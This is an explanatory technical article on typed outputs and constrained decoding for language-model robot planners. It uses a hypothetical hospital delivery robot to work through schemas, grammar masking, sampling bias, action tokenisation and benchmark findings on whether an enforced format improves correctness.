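# Typed and constrained outputs for robot control: what they guarantee and what they cannot prevent

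## What is a typed output, and where does it sit between a robot's model and its motors?

A typed output is an answer from a machine-learning model that must take one of a set of forms engineers fixed in advance, so that an ordinary program can check it before any machinery acts on it. The idea comes from programming languages, where a function that takes a number rejects a word. It became important in robotics around 2022, when researchers began using large language models (LLMs) to choose what a robot does next. LLMs are neural networks that produce text one small piece, or token, at a time. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from models that chose skills from a fixed list to coding agents that write and repair whole robot programs.

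An LLM's raw output is text, which can refer to a room that does not exist or a manoeuvre that the robot cannot perform. The software that drives the motors accepts only numbers within limits. Between the two, the text must become a definite command, and a typed output is the form that command takes.

### From a request to a turning wheel

Suppose a hospital has a delivery robot, a motorised cabinet that carries medicines and samples. It accepts only one kind of command, `go(place, speed)`. The place is one of 100 names on the hospital's map, such as `pharmacy` or `pathology_lab`. The speed is one of ten values, from 0.3 metres per second (a slow shuffle) to 3.0 (a jog) in steps of 0.3. The robot therefore accepts exactly 100 × 10 = 1,000 commands.

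A nurse tells the robot, "These blood samples are urgent, take them to pathology." Speech-recognition software turns the sound into text. The text and the list of places go to the planner, the component that chooses the robot's actions and their order. Here the planner is an LLM, though it could equally be a specialised model trained only for hospital errands. The LLM outputs `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)`. A short program confirms that the place and the speed are on their lists of allowed values. The map supplies the lab's coordinates, and a motion planner searches for a route there that avoids walls, beds and trolleys. The motion planner outputs a trajectory, a series of positions with a time for each.

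The controller turns that trajectory into motor commands many times a second. A common method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which works from the error $e(t)$, the gap between the wheel speed the trajectory calls for and the speed a sensor measures. Shanghai AI Laboratory's Physical Intelligence Team (2026), in *Physical AI*, gives the standard form:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

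Here $u(t)$ is the drive that the controller commands, and an engineer tunes the three constants $K$. The proportional term responds to the present error, the integral term to the error accumulated so far, and the derivative term to the error's rate of change. On a ramp between two buildings, the proportional term alone would leave the robot climbing steadily at a little under 1.5 m/s, because it produces a force against gravity only while some error remains. The integral term removes this shortfall by adding it up over time. Below the controller, a motor drive adjusts the voltage on the windings until the current, and with it the torque, matches the command.

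If the route is 60 metres long, the trip takes about 40 seconds. The LLM outputs two fields once for the whole trip, while a controller that runs 100 times a second computes 4,000 corrections along the way.

Information also flows upwards, since the planner needs feedback on whether the robot arrived. *Physical AI* distinguishes a task loop, which selects actions and evaluates their effects, from a local control loop, which regulates motion using sensors on the device. A protection path runs alongside both and can limit or cut the drive when it detects a dangerous condition.

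Engineers divide the path from model to motors into different numbers of layers. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, use three for a robot arm: a high-level planner, a middle layer that translates subtasks into calls on the robot's functions, and a low-level layer that plans trajectories and avoids collisions. *A Unified Control Framework, Mathematical Model, and Five-layer Closed-loop Case Study* (2026) uses five, including separate layers for modelling the world, computing a control sequence, and trimming that sequence to what is safe and feasible. Which boundary carries the typed output matters more than the number of layers. In the delivery robot, it is the top boundary, just below the language model, so a good deal of conventional software lies between the command and the wheels.

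Hong, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs*, put the boundary in the same place for a physical arm that pours liquids and grains. Given "Pour the water into the cup on the right", the language side of the system identifies the task as pouring and works out which container is the source and which is the target, but it never supplies a position or a trajectory. A single call to pick up the cup expands below the boundary into a fixed template of approach, grasp, lift and retreat. Motion-planning software checks the resulting movement for reachability and collisions before the arm moves.

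### The forms an output can take

A model could express the nurse's errand in several ways, which differ in how many steps remain between its output and the motors.

| Form of output | The errand in that form |
|---|---|
| Free text | "Take the samples to pathology, fairly quickly" |
| Program code | `if lift_free(): go("pathology_lab", 1.5)`, with an `else` branch for the ramp |
| Tool call | `{"name": "go", "arguments": {"place": "pathology_lab", "speed": 1.5}}` |
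| Symbolic plan | `load(samples)`, `move(ward_3, pathology_lab)`, `unload(samples)` |
| Discrete action tokens | bin 128 of 256 for forward speed, bin 131 of 256 for turning |
| Continuous motor values | left wheel 7.42 radians per second, right wheel 7.58 |

Free text needs a further interpreter before a machine can use it. Program code is far more exact and can contain branches, loops and arithmetic that run later without the model. A tool call is a single decision that the system executes immediately. Li and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the model issues one structured call per turn and picks the next after seeing the result. They note that these calls often go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for describing software functions to language models.

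In a symbolic plan, each action has formal preconditions and effects, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Sangchai and colleagues let the LLM describe only the problem at hand, while the description of what the robot can do stays fixed in hand-written code. A conventional solver then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. If the LLM invents an impossible goal, the solver finds no plan and the robot does not move.

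The last two rows of the table come from vision-language-action policies, models that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions. Movement is continuous, so a policy built on a language model needs a way to write it as tokens. According to *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the usual approach is to divide each dimension of the movement into 256 bins. OpenVLA, one such policy, uses the 256 least-used tokens in its language model's vocabulary to represent the bins, then predicts movement the same way it predicts text. Other policies output real numbers instead.

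Action tokens also have a type, but a very permissive one. With 256 bins for each of three translation and three rotation dimensions, the format allows $256^6$ distinct movements at every step, about 280 trillion, all equally valid. Little downstream can catch a bad one. *Physical AI* contrasts high-level proposals, which planning and constrained control can check, with policies that output motor torques, which leave little room for correction.

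Real systems often chain these forms. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) sorts model outputs into eight kinds, including language, code, trajectories, goal images and raw actions, and treats a robot's software as a series of modules in which each output guides the next. For example, a language plan might feed a policy that outputs wheel speeds. One robot can therefore have several interfaces, some typed more tightly than others.

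### Types, schemas and grammars

A type describes the set of values that an output or one of its fields may take. The type of the field `place` describes the set $P$ of 100 place names, and the type of `speed` describes the set $V$ of ten speeds.

A schema is a machine-readable statement of the fields a command must have and the type of each. In the robot framework of Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, every capability has a name, a description in prose and an `inputSchema`, following MCP. For the delivery robot the schema could read as follows, with dots in place of the remaining values:

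```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "place": {"enum": ["pharmacy", "pathology_lab", "ward_3", ...]},
    "speed": {"enum": [0.3, 0.6, 0.9, ..., 3.0]}
  },
  "required": ["place", "speed"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A grammar does a similar job for strings of characters. It is a finite set of rules that generates every permitted string and no other:

```
command → "go(" place ", " speed ")"
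place   → "pharmacy" | "pathology_lab" | "ward_3" | ...
speed   → "0.3" | "0.6" | "0.9" | ... | "3.0"
```

A program that reads the speed in `go(pharmacy, 1.50)` as a number and then checks it against the schema would accept the command, since 1.50 equals 1.5. The grammar excludes the command because no rule produces the characters `1.50`.

A well-formed command satisfies the type or schema of the interface, whether or not it is the right command. For the delivery robot, the set of well-formed commands is $W = P \times V$, every pairing of a place with a speed, and it has 1,000 members. `go(pharmacy)` is not in the set because a field is missing, and `go(pharmacy, 1.0)` is not because 1.0 is not one of the ten speeds. The type does not specify that speeds are in metres per second, so both sides of the interface have to agree on the unit separately.

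A model can violate a schema that is only written in its prompt. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Sim, Da Mota Bruno and Hagiwara, 2026) describes a household robot whose interface resembles `go(place, speed)`. The prompt instructs the model to use a fixed list of functions, such as `Navigation(arg)` and `Grasp(arg)`, and a fixed list of locations, such as `kitchen#side_table`. The evaluation counts undefined functions and invented arguments as failures, since the prompt cannot prevent them. To enforce a schema, engineers either block forbidden tokens while the model is writing or check the finished output and reject it if it fails.

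A specification is a formal statement of what the robot must always or never do. Suppose 30 of the 100 places are wards, and the hospital forbids commands that send the robot to a ward at more than 0.9 m/s. Three speeds remain for each ward and ten for every other place, so 30 × 3 + 70 × 10 = 790 commands comply and 210 well-formed commands do not. A designer could build this rule into the schema by listing the permitted pairs. That would not work for a rule such as "after visiting the isolation ward, go to the disinfection bay before any other ward", because whether a command complies depends on where the robot has been.

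### Three questions about a command

We can ask three separate questions about a command: does it parse, does it satisfy the stated rules, and is it the right thing to do now? Each requires different information to answer.

If the LLM answers the nurse with "heading to pathology", the output does not parse because it is not a well-formed command, which a program can detect from the characters alone. `go(ward_7, 2.1)` parses but breaks the speed rule, which a program can detect if it also has the rule. To detect a breach of the disinfection rule, it would also need a record of the robot's movements. `go(pharmacy, 1.5)` parses and breaks no rule, but it sends urgent blood samples to the wrong department, and a checker would need information about what the nurse meant to detect that.

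Even `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)` can be wrong if the nurse has not yet put the samples in the cabinet, or if the command arrives late. At 3.0 m/s, a robot that acts on a camera image one second old has moved three metres since the image was taken, and a trolley may have moved too. *Physical AI* therefore recommends that each command carry an expiry time, based partly on the age of the observations behind it, and that the receiving software discard the command once that time has passed. The monograph also notes that the message-passing software inside a robot carries typed information without supplying its physical meaning.

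Software engineers make a similar distinction for tool calls outside robotics. *Gecko* (2026), a simulated environment for testing such calls, first applies fixed rules to check that the tool exists, all required arguments are present, no unsupported ones are included, and each has the right basic type. A second language model then assesses whether the values make sense for the task. The fixed rules give the same result every time, but the second model's assessment is a judgment that can be wrong.

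The right command may not be among those that pass the first two questions. A carelessly written rule can forbid the best action, as when a ward runs out of a drug during an emergency and 0.9 m/s is too slow. Sometimes none of the 1,000 commands is right, because the interface cannot express what the nurse wants.

### Why designers restrict outputs, and what they give up

The most immediate reason to use typed outputs is that a program can parse a command such as `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)` without guesswork. If the program rejects a command, it can report which field was invalid.

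Typed outputs also make auditing easier. Hong and colleagues log every call with its parameters and convert failures into a few standard messages, such as one for an unreachable target, so that a person can later reconstruct what the model requested and what happened. *PhyAgentOS* (2026), a software platform for robots, records each handover between its planning layer and the layer that runs the robot. Because the commands are structured, people and programs can intervene before anything moves. The arm that Sangchai and colleagues built shows its plan to the user for approval or correction, and Wang and colleagues attach safety checks to the call itself, in code that the model cannot bypass.

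Designers also want to prove that commands stay within limits. With 1,000 commands, an engineer can prove that none requests more than 3.0 m/s by checking the ten speeds, and the proof holds whichever model chooses the command. Free text has no comparable list to check.

A typed output also prevents the robot from doing anything the interface cannot express. For example, nobody can tell the delivery robot to follow a porter, or to meet someone by the second lift if the map has no name for that spot. Using program code as the output relaxes this limit but does not remove it. Li and colleagues point out that programs in Code as Policies, an early system in which an LLM wrote robot code, could do only what the available perception and control functions allowed. A later system let programs set how stiffly an arm resists contact, which matters when a part has to slide into a tight fit. No combination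 of ordinary position commands could have specified that stiffness.

The delivery robot's interface also lacks a stop command, which is a more awkward gap. Even when the robot is halfway along a corridor, each of the 1,000 commands sends it somewhere, so the ability to halt has to come from outside the interface. Sangchai and colleagues use a spoken "STOP" that bypasses the planning layers. The planner also cannot ask the nurse which of two sample boxes she means. Wang and colleagues give their robots a tool for asking the user questions, and the hospital could add one too, but the questions would be free text, and no list could cover everything they might contain.

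## How is a model made to emit only well-formed commands?

A language model writes one token at a time. In constrained decoding, software limits the commands the model can write by setting the probability of every token that would break a stated constraint to zero before it picks the next token.

### From logits to tokens

A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model has a fixed vocabulary $V$ of many thousands of them. At each step the network reads the text so far and computes a number called a logit, $z_v$, for every token $v$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

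$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u \in V} e^{z_u}}$$

The software samples one token from these probabilities or, in greedy decoding, takes the most probable one. It appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

Suppose the hospital robot's LLM has written `go(` in reply to the nurse with the blood samples. Four possible next tokens have logits high enough to matter: `the` (3), `path` (2), `pharm` (1) and `ward` (0). The softmax gives them probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%, so the most likely continuation is something like `go(the pathology lab`, which is not a well-formed command.

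Constrained decoding sets the logit of `the` to minus infinity before the softmax. Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the software can no longer pick that token, and the probabilities of the other three scale up by the same factor, to 67%, 24% and 9%.

At every step, the software needs to know which tokens the grammar allows next. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) uses an incremental parser, a program that takes the grammar and the unfinished text and returns the allowed tokens. The paper noted that customers of commercial services such as OpenAI's could not use the method because those services did not reveal the model's probabilities. Providers have since built it into their services, and *Pre³* (2025) lists OpenAI and Alibaba Cloud among those that offer output in JSON, the bracketed format of the tool calls above.

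### Compiling the robot's grammar

For a simple grammar, the parser can be a finite automaton. This is a set of states with a table that gives the next state for each allowed token, one state in which to start, and one or more accepting states in which the text is complete. If the tokeniser splits the delivery robot's commands in the obvious places, the path to `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)` looks like this:

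| Text so far | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|
| nothing | `go` |
| `go` | `(` |
| `go(` | `path`, `pharm`, `ward` and the first tokens of the other places |
| `go(path` | `ology` |
| `go(pathology` | `_lab` |
| `go(pathology_lab` | a comma with a space |
| `go(pathology_lab, ` | `0`, `1`, `2`, `3` |
| `go(pathology_lab, 1` | `.` |
| `go(pathology_lab, 1.` | `2`, `5`, `8` |
| `go(pathology_lab, 1.5` | `)` |
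| `go(pathology_lab, 1.5)` | only the token that ends the output |

At each row, the software looks up the allowed tokens, masks the rest, samples one of the allowed tokens and moves to the next state. The LLM has a choice in only three rows, one for the place and two for the digits of the speed. If its logits favour a speed of 1.0, the mask removes the final `0` and the robot gets 1.2, 1.5 or 1.8 instead, with no error message.

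The automaton can use the same state after `go(pharmacy` as after `go(pathology_lab`, because the same ten speeds may follow. To build in the limit of 0.9 m/s for wards, an engineer would give the wards a separate state, from which the first digit can only be `0`. The automaton would then produce exactly the 790 commands that comply.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same process for JSON. The software converts the schema to a regular expression (a compact pattern for strings), compiles that into an automaton, and computes the mask for every state in advance. Finding the mask during generation then takes a single table lookup.

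A finite automaton cannot match brackets nested to an arbitrary depth, because it has no memory beyond its current state. The robot's tool calls nest objects only to a fixed depth, which a few extra states can handle. A robot program with `if` blocks inside other `if` blocks needs a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack. *DConstrain* (2026) uses a version for JSON schemas in which each grammar rule is its own small automaton. The parser pushes a return point onto the stack when the text enters a nested rule, and resumes from that point when the rule ends.

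The stack makes masks slower to compute, since the allowed tokens now depend on everything still open. XGrammar, a widely used engine, does some of this work beforehand. According to *XGrammar-2* (2026), it stores which tokens are always acceptable or always unacceptable at a given point in the grammar, and checks only the rest while the model writes. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) reports that vLLM, SGLang and TensorRT-LLM, all programs for running language models, support constrained output, so robotics teams seldom need to write their own engine.

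The original XGrammar had to compile every grammar in advance, a limit that *XGrammar-2* aims to remove. The limit matters for a robot that picks up objects, because its list of permitted objects may come from the latest camera image and change from one command to the next.

### What masking guarantees, and when

Let $L$ be the set of strings that the grammar generates. *ChopChop* (2025), which presents a general framework for constraining model outputs, calls a text completable if some continuation turns it into a member of $L$. Constrained decoding keeps the text completable at every step and permits the end token only when the text is already in $L$, so every completed output belongs to $L$. This guarantee doesn't depend on the model's behavior, so the delivery robot receives one of its 1,000 commands even if the LLM is badly trained, the prompt is malicious or the logits are random.

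*ChopChop* calls a decoder sound if everything it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if every string that satisfies the constraint has a non-zero probability of being produced. A sound but incomplete decoder can never produce some valid commands, and these might include the one that sends the robot to the pharmacy.

The guarantee covers only completed outputs, and software always limits output length. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that a model can keep opening brackets, each one legal, until it reaches the limit with none of them closed. In their function-calling tests, with a limit of 128 tokens, ordinary masking produced valid JSON about 95% of the time. They raised this to 100% by also masking any token that would leave the model unable to reach an accepting state within the remaining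 tokens. Their software works backwards from the limit to compute this for each state and each number of tokens remaining. Generation took 10% longer than with no constraint, compared with 8% longer for ordinary masking.

*Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) found that every invalid output in its experiments was invalid because it ran to the maximum length, as can happen when a model keeps repeating spaces or line breaks. The delivery robot's grammar contains no loops, so a limit longer than the longest command removes the problem. A JSON schema that allows any amount of white space between fields lacks this protection, and the receiving program should refuse any output that stopped before the end token.

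The LLM's vocabulary wasn't designed for robot commands, so the engine must also handle tokens that don't line up with the symbols of the grammar. For example, `_lab,` may be a single token that finishes a place name and begins the separator. An engine that recognises only whole grammar symbols would ban this token even though the text is valid. The model would then have to spell the command in an unfamiliar way, and *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that such misalignment can significantly lower accuracy. Conversely, an engine that checks only the start of each token would accept `);` because the bracket is legal, and let a stray semicolon through.

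The decoding engine runs every character of a token through the grammar's automaton and allows the token only if the resulting text can still be completed into a well-formed command. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes a way to save time by analysing the vocabulary and the grammar together beforehand. The guarantee depends on the engine implementing the check correctly, and *Accelerating Constrained Decoding with Token Space Compression* (2026) reports that one existing engine fails to mask invalid tokens in some contexts.

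Finally, at least one token must be allowed at every step. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) state this assumption in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic*, and a robot can easily violate it. If the list of objects to grasp comes from a camera that detects none, the schema allows no values. Every logit becomes minus infinity, the softmax divides zero by zero, and the engine has to report a failure.

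### Checking afterwards and trying again

The main alternative is to let the model write freely, validate the finished output, and ask again if validation fails. If a fraction $r$ of free outputs is well-formed and the attempts are independent, the software needs $1/r$ attempts on average, and the chance that $k$ attempts all fail is $(1-r)^k$. Three attempts all fail 0.1% of the time when $r = 0.9$ and 97% of the time when $r = 0.01$.

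Like masking, validation ensures that every accepted command is well-formed, but the model may not produce one in the time available. The robot therefore needs a fallback for when the attempts run out. A delivery robot parked at a ward can wait a few seconds for a second attempt, but a policy that updates an arm's movement many times a second doesn't have time for one.

Unlike masking, validation needs no access to logits, so it works with any model that returns text. The validator can be an ordinary program that looks up the robot's battery level or previous commands, which a grammar cannot do. It can also tell the model why a command failed. The two methods work well together, with a mask to enforce the format and a validator to catch truncated outputs and violations of rules that the grammar leaves out.

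Another benefit of retrying is that, unlike masking, it keeps well-formed commands in the same proportions as in the model's own distribution, provided the software repeats the same request without adding error messages.

### How masking changes the model's preferences

Suppose the hospital's map lists 30 wards, `ward_1` to `ward_30`, and a nurse asks for ward 31, which opened last week. The LLM gives 90% probability to commands that begin `go(ward` and 10% to commands that begin `go(reception`, where staff could redirect the robot. After `go(ward`, 99% of the probability goes to ward 31 and 1% to valid commands. Everything the LLM would write after `go(reception` is valid.

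Masking allows both beginnings because each can lead to a well-formed command, so the model picks `ward` 90% of the time. The mask then blocks `ward_31`. If the tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the model has already written the `3` when the mask removes the `1`, so the likely result is `ward_3` or `ward_30`, and the robot takes the medicines to a ward that nobody mentioned.

Discarding the invalid commands from the LLM's distribution over whole commands leaves $0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$ for the wards and $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$ for reception. The wards' share is then $0.009/0.109$, or about 8%. Retrying would give the same share but take about nine attempts per command. Greedy decoding with a mask does even worse here than sampling with one, because it picks `ward` every time.

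Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, gave the general formula. Let $P$ be the model's distribution and $w_{<i}$ the tokens before position $i$. To sample from $P$ restricted to valid outputs, the software must choose the next token with probability

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) = \frac{P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{<i}w_i)}{\sum_{v \in V} P(v \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{<i}v)}$$

where $c$ is the probability that the model, writing freely from that point, will end with a string in $L$. For the nurse's request, $c$ is 0.01 after `ward` and 1 after `reception`. Masking in effect rounds every non-zero value of $c$ up to 1. Nie and colleagues proved that masking gives the correct probabilities at a step only when $c$ is the same for all the allowed tokens.

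The effect also occurs in real models. Park and colleagues asked Mixtral, an open LLM, for a binary string ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time when unconstrained. They then imposed a grammar that permits `00000` and every five-digit string starting with 1. With masking, only 30% of outputs ended in 1, because any output that started with 0 had to be `00000`. Nie and colleagues compared the masked and correct distributions for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings. The probabilities that the two distributions gave to the same set of outputs could differ by 0.17 to 0.68.

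Computing $c$ exactly would mean adding up the probability of every possible continuation, which is impractical for most formats. Adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), an algorithm proposed by Park and colleagues, instead estimates $c$ from repeated samples. It begins with ordinary masking. After each sample, it records how much probability lay on the blocked tokens and lowers its estimate of $c$ along that path. If one draft ended in `ward_3`, the algorithm would record that most of the probability after `ward` lay on blocked tokens, and reception would be the more likely choice in the next draft. Over many samples the estimates converge on the true values. But the first draft is no better than with plain masking, so ASAp doesn't help a robot that acts on the first command it receives.

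Later methods also try to correct the first draft. Dang and colleagues keep several partial outputs at once and estimate $c$ with a small statistical model trained to imitate the LLM. This made generation three to ten times slower. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler predictor, trained on 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar, which estimates $c$ from the parser's current state and the candidate token. Its corrections brought the output roughly four to five times closer to the correct distribution than masking did, by a standard measure of divergence, and took at most 25% longer. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the LLM to suit the grammar and doesn't change the decoder.

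A robot with few commands may not need to estimate $c$. Nie and colleagues computed it exactly for JSON formats with up to 2,000 valid strings, which eliminated the distortion. The delivery robot's 1,000 commands fall within that range, although the software would need the LLM's probabilities along every command.

### Models that fill in several tokens at once

Masking as described so far assumes that the model generates text from left to right. Diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill in several positions at each pass, choosing the token for each position independently. Suppose such a model gives equal probability to speeds of 0.3 and 1.2, and fills in the first and last digits in the same pass. It will produce 0.3, 0.2, 1.3 and 1.2 equally often. Half the results, 0.2 and 1.3, are not on the robot's list, even though each digit belongs to a permitted speed.

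*Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) solves this for any format that a finite automaton can describe. Its algorithm first works backwards through the automaton, adding up the probability of all valid ways to finish from each state. It then works forwards, choosing tokens in proportion to those totals. In the example, it returns 0.3 and 1.2 half the time each, and never 0.2. The totals play the same role as $c$, and the algorithm can compute them exactly because the choices within a pass are independent. The correction applies to one pass at a time, and sampling exactly from the whole multi-pass process remains intractable.

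On one set of function-calling tasks, a diffusion model called Dream-7B produced well-formed calls only 31% of the time when sampling without constraints. The algorithm guaranteed that every call was well-formed. A direct implementation more than doubled the running time, so Dang and Ermon repeatedly split the sequence in half and processed the halves in parallel. On their hardware, a call then took 25.4 seconds, compared with 24.3 without constraints. Most of that time is spent running the model, and the delay would be much more acceptable for a hospital errand than for controlling a moving arm.

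The algorithm does not cover formats with unlimited nesting. *Lookahead-then-Verify* handles those by proposing tokens and checking whether the text can still be completed. However, Dang and Ermon note that such methods may find no acceptable proposal within a finite number of tries. *DConstrain* extends the automaton approach to the nested rules of JSON schemas.

### Policies with no malformed actions

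Policies that turn camera images directly into movements can have a simpler guarantee, because engineers can design a set of tokens in which every sequence stands for a movement. *RT-2* (2023), an early policy of this kind, used the 256-bin format that OpenVLA later adopted. Each action is a short string of bin numbers, and *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) gives the example `1 128 91 241 5 101 127`. RT-2 can also answer questions in words, so during robot tasks the software masks all tokens except the action tokens.

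Converting between movements and tokens takes simple arithmetic. If a movement $a$ ranges from −1 to 1, its bin is the whole-number part of $256(a+1)/2$, and the decoder returns the centre of that bin. A value of 0.300 falls in bin 166 and comes back as 0.301. The automaton for this format only has to count tokens, since the same 256 are available at every position until the action is complete. The length is fixed, each value is exactly one token, and the mask is never empty, so all the conditions of the guarantee hold.

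Binning produces long outputs because policies usually predict a chunk of several future movements together, and each dimension needs one token at every time step. An arm with seven dimensions and a chunk of 32 steps needs 224 tokens. *TOAST* (2026) describes a method called FAST that shortens the output in two stages. FAST first rewrites each dimension's path as a sum of slow and fast oscillations, most of whose amplitudes round to zero, and then merges common runs of the rounded amplitudes into single tokens.

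The shorter format loses the automatic guarantee. FAST tokens expand into different quantities of numbers, and the decoder needs exactly 224. A sequence that expands into 220 does not decode to an action, even though each of its tokens is valid. With binning, every token sequence decodes to an action, a property that *OAT* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls total decodability. Without it, the software may have to pad the output, cut it short, reject it or use constrained decoding, as *Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains.

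Several newer tokenisers restore the property with neural networks. In *ActionCodec* (2026), one network compresses the chunk into a few entries from a learned table, and a second network decodes any sequence of entries into movement. Tokenisers of this kind can reduce 32 steps to as few as eight tokens. OAT adds an order to the tokens by training its decoder on shortened sequences. The first token gives a rough version of the whole movement and later ones refine it, so an interrupted output still decodes to a usable action.

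Total decodability also means that random tokens produce a movement. Binning keeps that movement within the range the engineers chose, but a decoder network's output has no such limit unless someone adds one.

Many recent policies no longer generate action tokens when they run. *Vision-Language Models Are Joint Denoisers in Robotic Action Generation* (2026) describes a shift to diffusion and flow generators, which start with random numbers and refine them into a movement. Some of these policies still use action tokens during training but don't use the token logits when controlling the robot. The generators output a fixed-shape array of real numbers, so a token mask cannot be applied. Any limit on the values has to be enforced by checking the numbers.

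## Does a valid format make a command more likely to be right?

Constrained decoding ensures that the delivery robot receives one of its 1,000 commands, but not that the command sends it to the right place. Researchers test whether enforcing a format also improves the content by scoring the same outputs twice, once for form and once for correctness. Their results range from large gains in correctness to large losses, depending largely on how often the model would produce malformed output without the constraint and whether the format leaves it room to reason.

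### Function calls with and without a schema

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, tested open models from four families on version 4 of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Each item gives the model a request and a description of the available functions, and the model has to write the right call. Verma ran each model with five random seeds, using 40 requests of each kind per seed, first in the model's native output style and then with a schema enforced during decoding. A program compared the function name and arguments with the expected ones. The benchmark doesn't run the functions or control a robot, so "correct" means only that the call matches the expected call.

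| Model | Well-formed, native | Well-formed, with schema | Correct, native | Correct, with schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time without the schema. Adding it changed their accuracy by 0.0 percentage points, and nearly half their calls were still wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised validity by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5. Verma thinks the accuracy gain probably came from calls that had the right content in a form the parser rejected, but the book doesn't include the call-by-call comparison needed to confirm this. Verma left the fourth family out of the comparison because it wrapped its calls in its own format, which the scoring program could not read.

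At Qwen3-8B's rates, 200 requests would produce 169 well-formed calls without the schema, 104 of them correct. The schema would add 31 well-formed calls but only 11 correct ones, so the number of well-formed but wrong calls would rise from 65 to 85. A robot's software can reject a malformed call and keep the robot still, but those 20 additional wrong calls would pass the format check.

The benchmark also includes requests that none of the available functions can fulfill, so the right response is to make no call. Qwen3-8B made no call in 91.5% of these cases, Llama in 79.0% and Mistral in only 46.0%, although Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed. A mask that permits only `go(place, speed)` would reduce the delivery robot's score on these requests to zero. To let the model decline, a designer has to add something like `no_action()` to the grammar.

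### Plans in a simulated grid world

Omelchenko and Strukov (2025), in *Impact of decoding methods in LLMs*, found larger benefits when they tested ten open models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma3 and Llama3.2 families. The models planned actions for an agent that had to find a key, sometimes inside a box, and open a door in Minigrid, a simulated two-dimensional world. The schema allowed one to seven actions per plan, such as "go to" or "pick up", applied to a door, a key or a box.

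They scored each plan by how much of its beginning matched a reference plan. If the reference has $n$ steps, and $\sigma_i$ is 1 when the first $i$ steps all match and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i$$

A four-step plan that first goes wrong at step three scores 2/4, and one that goes wrong at step one scores zero. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent would reach the door, so a different plan that would also reach it can lose points.

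DeepSeek-R1:1.5b and Gemma3n:e4b produced malformed output more than half the time without a mask. With a mask, every plan was valid, and accuracy rose for most models. Averaged over the three environments, the relative improvement was 151% for Llama3.2:3b, 70% for DeepSeek-R1:8b and 45% for Gemma3n:e4b. Qwen3:30b, which was already highly accurate, did not improve, and Qwen3:8b's accuracy fell by 1.4%.

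Masking also made planning 17 to 25 times faster for Qwen3:4b and six to eight times faster for Qwen3:30b. The prompt told the models to output only JSON, but without the mask these two wrote long chains of reasoning first. The mask allowed no text before the plan, so they wrote far fewer tokens. Masking does not make each token faster to generate, and in Verma's tests, which measured tokens per second, enforcing JSON slowed generation by a factor of 1.05 to 1.27.

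Some of the accuracy gains also came from cutting the reasoning short. Omelchenko and Strukov limited outputs to 4,096 tokens, and in the hardest environment both DeepSeek-R1 models used all of them before producing a plan. A higher limit might have let the models finish some of those plans without a mask, but it would have taken even longer.

### How both results can hold

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a short proof that helps to reconcile the two studies. Let $P(Y)$ be the probability that a model writes the command $Y$ freely. At step $t$ on the way to $Y$, let $Z_t$ be the total probability of the tokens that the mask allows. Masking divides the probability of each allowed token by $Z_t$, so for any well-formed command of $T$ tokens

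$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y) = \frac{P(Y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T} \ge P(Y)$$

because no $Z_t$ is greater than 1. Masking therefore cannot make the right command less likely than it was in a single free attempt, as long as the right command is well-formed and the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same. If the model never writes anything malformed, every $Z_t$ is 1 and the mask has no effect, which fits the results for Llama and Mistral.

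Let $w$ be the fraction of free outputs that are well-formed, $q$ the fraction of those that are right, and $g$ the fraction of right commands among those that replace malformed outputs. Masking raises accuracy from $wq$ to $wq + (1-w)g$. For Qwen3-8B's function calls, $1-w$ was 0.155 and the gain was 0.055, so $g$ was about 0.35. In the planning study, $1-w$ was above 0.5 for the least reliable models, so masking could raise their accuracy by much more.

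The proof applies equally to wrong commands. When the nurse asked for the missing ward 31, masking raised the probability that the robot would be sent to another ward from 0.9% to 90%.

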